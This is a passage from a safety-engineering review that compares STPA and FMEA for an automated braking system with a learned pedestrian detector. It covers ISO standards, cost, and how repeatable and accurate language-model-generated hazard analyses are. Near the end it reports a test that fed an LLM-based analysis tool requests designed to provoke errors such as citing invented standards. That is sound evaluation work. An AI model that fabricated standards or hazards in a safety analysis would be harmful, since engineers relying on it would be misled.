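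The learned model gets much less attention than the wiring. The requirement for it is "sufficient" training, followed by tests that reduce unknown scenarios to an "acceptable" level. A test engineer couldn't tell from this when to stop testing. A team could use the eleven-step template of Schmitt and colleagues to replace the single line about training data with rows on who requested the data, who checked them and how the test set was chosen.

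Giving each cause its own row also brings back a weakness of FMEA, because the team can easily overlook small delays that are dangerous only when they occur together.

### One tree for failures and insufficiencies

Zeller starts from component fault trees, in which each component has its own small fault tree and engineers connect the trees in the same way as the components. He adds functional insufficiencies to the trees, so that one diagram can show how a broken part and an inadequate algorithm lead to the same hazard.

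For the braking example, the top of such a tree could be "the car hits a pedestrian". Beneath it, an AND gate would join "the system does not brake in time" and "the driver does not brake in time". Under the first of these, an OR gate would join a broken camera, a detector that doesn't recognise people at dusk, and a tracker that responds too slowly. Analysts could take these branches from STPA's loss scenarios, which would partly answer Thomas's objection that fault trees give them no systematic way to find branches.

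Putting numbers on the tree is harder, because the detector's insufficiency depends on conditions that also affect the driver. Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at dusk, while the driver overlooks 5% by day and 20% at dusk. If one encounter in ten happens at dusk, the average rates are 3.8% for the detector and 6.5% for the driver. Multiplying them suggests that both miss the same person 0.25% of the time. But treating day and dusk separately gives:

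0.9 × 2% × 5% + 0.1 × 20% × 20% = 0.49%

The simple tree would therefore underestimate the risk by about half. Analysts can correct this by calculating the tree separately for each condition. They could also use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of one event can depend on others. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2026 study that combined a Bayesian network with STPA to estimate the risk of runway incursions.

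VDA doubts that fault trees can give useful probabilities for software, because no sound failure statistics exist for it. However, engineers can measure a learned detector's miss rate.

### Grading unsafe control actions

Carmakers already grade hazards with a method called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). For each dangerous situation, a team rates severity (S) from 0 to 3, exposure (E) from 1 to 4, and controllability (C) from 0 to 3. Exposure is how often cars are in the situation. A controllability of 3 means people can hardly avoid the harm. Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous engineering. Lower risks get the label "quality management" (QM).

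Teams look up the level in a table, which Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce. When all three ratings are at least 1, the result depends only on their sum:

| S + E + C | Level | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | D | 1 |
| 9 | C | 3 |
| 8 | B | 6 |
| 7 | A | 8 |
| 6 or less | QM | 18 |

STPA has no step that produces these levels, but Mallya found that she could add one without changing the rest of the method. In one of her UCAs, the battery's controller connects the battery too late while the car is on a highway and its engine isn't working, so the car slows down unexpectedly. She rated this S3, E4 and C2, which gives level C. The STPA had already supplied the driving situation, because every UCA needs a context. Mallya warns that her ratings are only examples, since the analysts weren't experts on the subject.

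Zhong and colleagues assign a UCA an ASIL in several situations and keep the highest. The missing steering command is rated B on a highway curve with a barrier beside it, but C at night on a city street with pedestrians, because they judge the harm harder to avoid there. An unrequested steering command is rated D. They assign no ASIL when a driver stops steering too soon, presumably because ASILs apply to electrical and electronic systems.

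They also record whether each situation needs an analysis of functional insufficiencies. All six situations they print are marked yes, so this column doesn't help with ranking.

Here are two UCAs from the braking example with invented ratings:

| UCA | Situation | S | E | C | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not command full braking while the car is closing on a pedestrian | A street at dusk | 3 | 3 | 2 | B |
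| Commands full braking while the road ahead is clear | A motorway with a lorry close behind | 2 | 4 | 3 | C |

Ghost braking ranks above hitting a pedestrian, as it did with the RPN, but the reason is easier to discuss. The lower level for hitting a pedestrian depends partly on the driver braking in time. If the team decides that drivers who trust the system won't be watching, controllability becomes 3 and both UCAs are rated C.

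These levels rank UCAs but not their causes. In the method of Zhong and colleagues, every cause gets the same level as its UCA, so a loose camera connector and a shortage of dusk scenes would both get a B. The level also stays the same after retraining, because exposure measures how often the car meets the situation, not how often the detector makes a mistake.

FMEA scores can fill this gap. A team could use the ASIL to decide which UCA to work on first, then use the FMEA occurrence and detection scores to choose among its causes. This makes more sense than multiplying all the ratings into one number, because the two rankings serve different purposes. VDA gives FMEA a similar role, noting that a team must also do an FMEA if it wants an RPN for its STPA results.

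### Which terms correspond?

Mallya compares STPA's outputs with the columns of a car-industry FMEA. She uses a system-level FMEA, because comparing a UCA of the car with a cracked solder joint would make little sense. The next table covers mostly the same outputs and columns, with a judgement of how well each pair fits.

| STPA | FMEA | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Effect on people or property | Partial: an FMEA effect can also be a minor nuisance |
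| Hazard | Effect on the whole system | Partial: a hazard need not start with a failure |
| Control structure | Block diagram of parts and functions | Partial: a block diagram may omit who commands whom |
| Control action | Function | Partial: many functions are not commands |
| Unsafe control action | Failure mode of a controller | Partial: the controller may meet its specification |
| Context of the UCA | No column of its own | None |
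| Process model | No column of its own | None |
| Loss scenario | Cause | Partial: a scenario can combine several causes |
| Safety constraint | Recommended action | Partial: a constraint is a condition, while an action is a task |
| No equivalent | Severity, occurrence and detection scores | None |
| No equivalent | Person responsible and deadline | None |

Because the worksheet has no column for context, somebody might shorten UCA-1 to "no braking command", leaving out the pedestrian and the driver. A test engineer who saw only the worksheet could then test the command on an empty track in daylight and mark the row as finished.

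"Hazard" also has a narrower meaning in ISO 26262, which counts only hazards caused by malfunctions. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by including performance limits and foreseeable misuse in their definition. But they count only injuries as losses, so an STPA team that adopted their method unchanged would have to drop L-2, damage to the car or other property, from its list.

Zhong and colleagues also add a type of UCA for a command that the controller gives correctly but the actuator carries out wrongly. Leveson and Thomas would put this in the fourth step, as a safe command that the system doesn't carry out. A team that mixed the two versions could record the same brake fault once as a UCA and again as a cause.

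### What do the standards ask for?

The three main standards cover different parts of the braking problem:

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | The camera's connector comes loose |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | The detector works as built but misses people at dusk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, in addition to the other two | The training and test data contain too few dusk scenes |

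ISO 26262 requires a HARA, followed by safety analyses that become stricter as the ASIL rises and can include FMEAs and fault trees. The 2011 edition, which Mallya studied, doesn't mention STPA, but she concludes that a team can still use STPA and comply with the standard if it adds the missing ratings.

Under ISO 21448, as Abbaspour and colleagues explain it, a hazard needs further assessment if its severity and controllability are both above zero. The standard has no levels like the ASIL, and both UCAs in the braking example need further assessment whatever their ASIL. The team must then justify the remaining risk, for example by showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent driver, or that its benefits outweigh any new dangers. The team turns this general goal into measurable targets for particular kinds of scenario.

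ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the model and its data. Abbaspour and colleagues say a team should derive these requirements from several sources, including safety analyses and insufficiencies that appear in use, and link each one to a requirement for the data set. They list FMEA and STPA among the suitable analyses. The standard also calls for monitoring in use and for re-approval of a modified AI system before its release.

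Abbaspour and colleagues give examples of such requirements for the component that judges whether a road is suitable for hands-off driving. One is that its accuracy may not vary by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between dry and wet roads. In the braking example, a similar limit for day and dusk would have stopped the retraining team from releasing the version that missed 1% of people by day but 15% at dusk.

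Another of their requirements has an ambiguous pass criterion. The component must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It also calculates a confidence score at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a classification, ten hours contain at least 180,000 of them, so the 99% limit would allow at least 1,800 errors while the other limit allows one. Abbaspour and colleagues offer these figures only as a proof of concept, but a real team would have to decide whether to count images, encounters or hours.

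VDA's non-binding guide describes 15 methods and how to choose among them. It rates both FMEA and STPA as suitable for software and says a combination of methods is often best. But its flowchart for safety-related projects starts with a design FMEA, adds a fault tree and a software safety analysis for higher ASILs, and ends with a check that parts assumed to be independent are. The chart includes neither STPA nor an ISO 21448 analysis, so a team that followed only the chart might record the detector's trouble at dusk as just another row in the FMEA.

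### Following one missed pedestrian through both methods

A joined analysis of UCA-1 could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | L-1: Death or serious injury |
| Hazard | H-1: The car does not keep a safe distance from a person or object |
| UCA | UCA-1: The brake controller does not command full braking while the car is closing on a pedestrian at an unsafe speed and the driver is not braking |
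| Loss scenario | A woman crosses at dusk. The detector draws no box, so the brake controller's process model shows a clear road. The training data contain too few dusk scenes, and the tests took place mostly in daylight |
| FMEA row | The detector misses a pedestrian at dusk: 10 × 4 × 6 = 240, Action Priority High |
| Test | 300 encounters at dusk, with no more than 8 late or missed detections |
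| Safety constraint | The brake controller must command full braking while the car is closing on a pedestrian at an unsafe speed and the driver is not braking |
| Trigger | Every new version of the detector reopens the loss scenario and the FMEA row |

The team needs both methods to write the test. The FMEA's detection score of 6 draws attention to the lack of dusk runs, while the STPA's timing scenario helps the team decide what counts as a miss. At 72 km/h, the car may need 35 metres to stop with slow brakes, worn tyres and a late image, and the team might add a 5-metre margin. The detector must then find the person in three images in a row, as the tracker requires, before the car is within 40 metres of them. A later detection counts as a miss, even if the box is perfect.

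The limit of 8 comes from the team's target, which in this example is to miss fewer than 5% of pedestrians at dusk. A detector that missed 5% or more would have at most a 3.4% chance of passing, while one that missed 2% would pass about 85% of the time. These figures assume that the encounters are independent, so the team has to vary the people, clothes and roads.

The detector could also pass by reporting pedestrians everywhere, so the team needs a limit on false stops. To be 95% confident that the car makes fewer than one false stop per 100,000 km, the team would need about 300,000 km of driving without any. The team could replay recorded drives through the new version instead of sending cars out each time.

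The table doesn't show that the brake controller can violate the safety constraint while following its own rule exactly, because it can't brake for a person who hasn't been reported to it. The team could add a constraint that the controller is able to meet, requiring it to tell the driver that pedestrian braking is unavailable whenever the road is darker than in the tests the detector passed. For this, the controller would need a light reading, which it doesn't receive in the current design.

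### When should the team repeat the analysis?

Retraining doesn't require a completely new STPA. The losses and hazards stay the same, and so do most of the UCAs. The team could agree on rules like these in advance:

| Change | What the team repeats |
|---|---|
| The detector has new training images but the same inputs and outputs | All tests on the new version; its occurrence and detection scores; the loss scenarios that depend on them |
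| The car gets a new camera or the tracker a new rule | The control structure and loss scenarios for that part; the related FMEA rows; the tests |
| The manufacturer starts selling the car in a country with longer winter nights | The exposure ratings; the miss rate for the new mix of day and dusk; tests on local roads |
| A driver reports a miss that no loss scenario explains | The list of causes, then the FMEA and tests for any new cause |

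Once the team has added dusk scenes and dusk runs, the FMEA row could have a Low Action Priority, and a team using only FMEA could stop there. In the joined analysis, the scenario stays open until the new version passes the dusk test, even if a one-point change in someone's estimate lowers the priority.

A successful installation also doesn't show that an update is safe. VDA uses an event tree to analyse a software update for a safety-critical control unit, such as the brakes, through the download, an integrity check, the installation and the restart. With assumed probabilities for each step, the update succeeds 98.3% of the time. A new detector could complete all four steps and still miss more people at dusk than the version it replaced.

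The team has to make a similar comparison when it uses a supplier's analysis. VDA gives the example of a sensor that the supplier specifies for up to 85°C but the carmaker installs where temperatures can reach 100°C. The supplier's analysis may be correct and still not apply to this car. The supplier of a pedestrian detector could state the lighting, speeds and camera positions for which its FMEA holds, and the carmaker could compare these with the contexts in its STPA.

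### Does combining them find more for the same effort?

A combined analysis can easily record the same problem three times, as a UCA, a failure mode and a situation in the HARA. If the team later changes one entry and forgets the others, they will no longer match. Giving the problem one number and linking all three entries to it would help.

VDA also suggests grouping equivalent failure modes. For example, the driver's and passenger's airbags have different functions, but their signals follow the same kind of path, so one entry can cover both. Grouping works less well for a learned detector. A missed pedestrian follows the same path through the car by day and at dusk, but merging the two entries would hide the difference in how often each happens.

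Zhong and colleagues make the strongest claim for an extended STPA. They report that their version found 67.7% more causes than an FMEA in one case, and 42.1% more than a fault tree in another. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers tested their own method, published no data with the article, and don't report how long each analysis took. Their guide words also cover things like corrosion, electromagnetic interference and network attacks, and a longer list of guide words could produce more causes in either an STPA or an FMEA.

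Studies differ on whether an STPA finds everything in an FMEA. If it reliably did, a team would need the FMEA only for its scores. Zhong and colleagues cite a study of a cooling system at a nuclear power plant in which an STPA identified every hazard scenario that FMEA and other methods had found before. But in the collision-avoidance study, some FMEA rows had no match in the STPA.

None of these studies compared a combination with the same amount of work on one method. Sulaman and colleagues proposed giving different teams different methods, and researchers could extend that test to combinations. Some teams would spend 40 hours on an FMEA, some 40 hours on an STPA, and some 20 hours on each. Others would split the 40 hours between two people doing separate FMEAs. If the mixed teams found more serious, relevant hazards than all the others, the combination would probably be the reason. If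 two separate FMEAs did just as well, a second analyst might be as useful as a second method.

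## What do the analyses cost, and do different analysts reach the same results?

Rismani and colleagues spent 10 to 12 hours on each of their six analyses of the image generator, or 60 to 72 hours in total, not counting the time they needed to learn about the product. They also held three 90-minute workshops and eight one-hour interviews, which add 12.5 hours. Engineers inside the company would already know much of what the researchers learned in these meetings. But the STPAs produced only unsafe control actions and safety requirements, so a team that also wrote loss scenarios would probably need longer.

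*STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a slower, part-time analysis of a programme that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week for about four months, and put the total at about 50 hours. This is apparently in person-hours, since three people meeting for an hour a week over 17 weeks would spend 51. The facilitators called the result accurate but not exhaustive. An hour a week fits easily around other work, but the retraining team in the braking example could have released another detector before a four-month analysis was finished.

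The work in STPA grows quickly with the size of the diagram. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of the four types per control action. With four kinds of loss scenario for each unsafe control action, there could be 320 scenarios, which would take about 53 hours to write at ten minutes each.

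FMEA is also labour-intensive and depends on experts from several departments, according to Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*. They add that companies often treat it as a compliance exercise, in which case even a short analysis may be a waste of time.

### Learning the method

Google first used STPA in 2020 and now applies it to software design, according to slides from SREcon (2025), a conference for reliability engineers. In the USENIX article *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Sloss (2024) describe using STAMP to make the company's production systems more resilient. They write that Google had mostly worked to make its systems behave as designed, and that the new question is whether the design itself is correct.

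In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Google reports that new teams often discover missing or inadequate feedback as soon as they draw a control structure. Most developers think carefully about commands but spend less time on feedback. However, Google found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop, and choosing the right level of detail was a major challenge.

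Training can therefore take more time than the first analysis. Ten engineers at a two-day workshop spend 160 working hours, more than twice the time all six analyses of the image generator took. The company can use the training again in later projects, but a team that wants to analyse only one product can't. Google's experience mostly concerns outages in online services, so it provides little evidence of how well STPA works for a learned component.

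### What did practitioners think of the methods?

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. The participants assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and none was an expert in safety engineering. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten. These are the main reactions:

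| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Clear, ordered steps; similar to exercises some participants already used | Starts with stakeholders and losses; shows how a model fits into a larger system |
| Weaknesses | No systematic way to examine how people interact with the model | Control loops can misrepresent relationships between people |
| Obstacles to using it | Hard to divide a model into functions | Unfamiliar ideas; more coordination between teams |

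Participants had trouble setting the boundaries of an analysis with both methods. One researcher said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system. Others asked how an analysis would work for a general-purpose model, such as an image generator, before anyone knew how people would use it. Participants also worried about FMEA's scores, because they often had no idea whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely.

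These are first impressions from participants who hadn't used the methods. They are better evidence of what might discourage a company from adopting the methods than of how well either one finds hazards.

### Which obstacles lie in the organisation?

A better method wouldn't remove many of the obstacles that participants described. Companies reward product teams for launching features and research teams for publishing papers, and a risk analysis can delay both. In some companies, ethical review was optional. Even when reviewers found a problem, they might have no power to make the product team fix it, and some fixes could take months or years.

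One product manager said the two methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". The manager thought companies would have to hire a new type of person and change how they reward engineers. In the braking example, an analyst could find the shortage of dusk scenes in an afternoon but still be unable to delay the next release.

Participants also thought STPA would need more training than FMEA, and they wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they tried it. That demand is reasonable, but researchers can't easily collect such evidence until companies try the method.

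Rismani and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools can't readily support machine-learning systems. Martelaro's team blamed weak incentives, the pace of the industry, and a tendency to underestimate the effort a robust system requires. Rismani's larger study found the same problems with incentives and pace, but its participants were more positive about the structure that FMEA and STPA provide.

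### Suppliers who cannot see the whole car

The car industry has plenty of safety engineers, but those who work for suppliers may not have the information they need for STPA. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023), in *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, interviewed 14 safety experts with an average of 12 years' experience in safety. Twelve said that carmakers and suppliers don't share full technical details, twelve that the supplier of a subsystem doesn't receive a definition of the whole vehicle function, and eight that suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios. A supplier without this information can't complete the first step of STPA, because it doesn't know enough about the car to identify the hazards.

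Nouri and colleagues propose a version of STPA called Sub-STPA, in which a supplier starts from safety requirements the carmaker has already derived and models only its own subsystem. In their example, a vision supplier would model two elements instead of eight, which they say cuts the effort to about a quarter. They based this estimate on a comparison of two diagrams, not on measured time. The carmaker still has to analyse the other elements, so some of the work moves from the supplier to the carmaker.

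Eleven of the 14 experts recommended Sub-STPA for such a supplier. This result is more credible because the interviewer hadn't told them which version was the researchers' own. But the experts had only seen a presentation of each version and hadn't tried either.

Sub-STPA could also miss the timing problem in the braking example, because a detector supplier could analyse its network thoroughly without learning that the tracker ignores a person until the third image. The carmaker would have to find this problem and turn it into a requirement for the supplier.

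### Why would two teams reach different results?

The choice of what to include in the analysis can affect the results more than the analysts' judgement. Rismani and colleagues warn that results can differ drastically depending on the scope. The control structure in the braking example has six control actions, and analysts check each for four types of unsafe control action, which makes 24 questions. A team that includes only the brake controller, which has two control actions, has eight questions. It would leave out the other 16 even if it answered those eight exactly as a team that included all six actions did.

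Teams can reach different results even when they agree on the scope. Younus and colleagues note that FMEA teams often identify failure modes by brainstorming, which makes the results subjective. If a system has no history of failures, the team has to speculate about causes and effects. Worksheets also use inconsistent terms, so a reader may not notice that two rows describe the same problem.

A defender of either method can reply that a written analysis at least lets other people question these choices. For example, the published STPA of a collision-avoidance system left out the driver, which any reader can see from its list of controllers. If an engineer had considered the hazards without writing them down, nobody could check whether she had also forgotten the driver.

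This is a good argument for writing the analysis down, though the benefit depends on who reviews it. Colleagues with the same background may share the author's blind spots, and several of the interviewed practitioners worried about who took part when teams defined risks. An outside reviewer might notice what they miss, but a supplier that keeps its design secret won't want to show the diagram to an outsider.

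### Repeating an analysis with language models

To test repeatability directly, several teams would apply the same method to the same system without conferring. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, using language models instead of teams. In their tool, a model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates a blank entry for every control action and every type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply.

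Five models analysed the same descriptions of three systems: automatic emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone that lands itself. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The blank entries prevent a model from skipping a question about its own diagram, but the model can still draw a diagram with too few controllers. Some of the fourfold difference may therefore come from drawing the diagram, the second step of STPA, rather than from identifying unsafe control actions, the third.

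Repeated runs of the same model were more consistent. The researchers repeated the analyses with four of the models, changing the random seed, a number that controls the random choices in a model's output. In 11 of 12 cases, the standard deviation of the number of unsafe control actions was no more than 12% of the mean. This shows only that the lists had similar lengths, and they could still have had no entries in common.

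Comparing the entries themselves is harder. The tool originally matched them by their identifiers, and reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. The researchers then changed it to compare words:

Similarity = number of words in both entries / number of different words in either entry

The tool leaves out common words such as "the" and counts a match if the similarity is above 0.4. "Brakes late for pedestrian" and "delayed deceleration, person ahead" describe the same problem but have a similarity of zero. When the researchers used another language model to compare meanings, the share of matching losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. They treat this as an upper limit. In a comparison of human teams, a low overlap could also just mean that the teams chose different words.

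### Are the models' analyses any good?

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help with an STPA of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2, but a person reading one hazard a minute would need more than 19 hours to get through the resulting list.

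Hong and colleagues used the model to help merge the list into 50 hazards, far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend. Some aren't hazards as the handbook defines them. For example, "lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing safeguard. The model also generated 10 to 15 designs for dealing with each hazard, but the team pursued designs for only three hazards.

The researchers found some problems that seem worth fixing. For example, the chatbot might recommend trails in dangerous conditions, and their first design for monitoring it didn't ensure that anyone would regularly look at the dashboard. But they judged the results themselves and didn't measure accuracy, so the study mainly shows that a model can produce many suggestions cheaply.

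Raeisdanaei and colleagues did measure accuracy. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system, together with losses, hazards and examples from the STPA handbook, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA then labelled them:

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
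| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is hard to believe. The list of hazards included some from other systems in the handbook. Of the 50 loss scenarios, 22 concerned these other hazards, and the annotators labelled all 22 correct and useful. One was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. The researchers define an entry as incorrect if it doesn't concern the system or its surroundings. If all 22 were irrelevant, only 27 of the 50 would count as correct and useful.

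Some of the scenarios that do concern aircraft are also weak. "Structural failure of aircraft wing results in loss of airframe integrity" describes only a component failure, which Leveson and Thomas advise against listing, and it doesn't explain any braking command.

The unsafe control actions are more convincing. The annotators accepted 39 of the model's 50 as useful, including braking during the take-off roll and braking too late after a rejected take-off. However, this figure doesn't measure how many of the system's unsafe control actions the model missed. If the system had 60 in total, the model would have missed 21. A reviewer can reject a bad entry in seconds, but checking the model's entries won't show her which ones are missing.

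The handbook is also public, so GPT-4o may have seen the example during training. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge this and cite two earlier studies in which about half or less of a model's output was correct. They attribute their better results partly to giving the model the whole diagram. They would need to test the tool on an unpublished system to show that the diagram improved the results.

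### Turning STPA on the tool

Tetteh and colleagues also used their tool to analyse a description of the tool itself. An STPA tool based on a language model can cite a safety standard that does not exist, write a requirement too vague to test, or fail to record which model wrote which entry. Before the test, the researchers had written 21 principles for the tool's analyses and eight for its operation, such as logging every request to a model. They then checked whether the analysis mentioned the same points.

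The two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, together covered 18 of the 21 principles in one set and all eight operating principles in the other. GPT-4o and its smaller version together covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. But coverage was measured by a program that searched for key phrases, and its results depended on how much text it searched. When the researchers expanded the tool's description from 227 to 490 words without adding any components, the weaker pair's score on the operating principles rose from three to eight.

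The researchers also asked GPT-4o to judge some of the analyses. Its agreement with the search program had a kappa of 0.39, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If the two would agree on half the items by chance, this kappa means they agreed on about 70%.

In another test, the tool received 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as citing invented standards. With the 21 principles in its instructions, its average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. This suggests that specific instructions help, although the researchers wrote both the principles and the scoring rules.

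Practising safety engineers haven't scored any of these analyses, and Tetteh and colleagues consider such scoring the most important check still missing. A company could do a small version of this check by having an engineer write her own list before she sees the model's. In the workflow that Raeisdanaei and colleagues propose, the engineer reviews the model's entries and then adds her own, so she may stop looking once the list seems long enough. Writing her list first would take more time, but entries that appear only on it would show what the model had missed.
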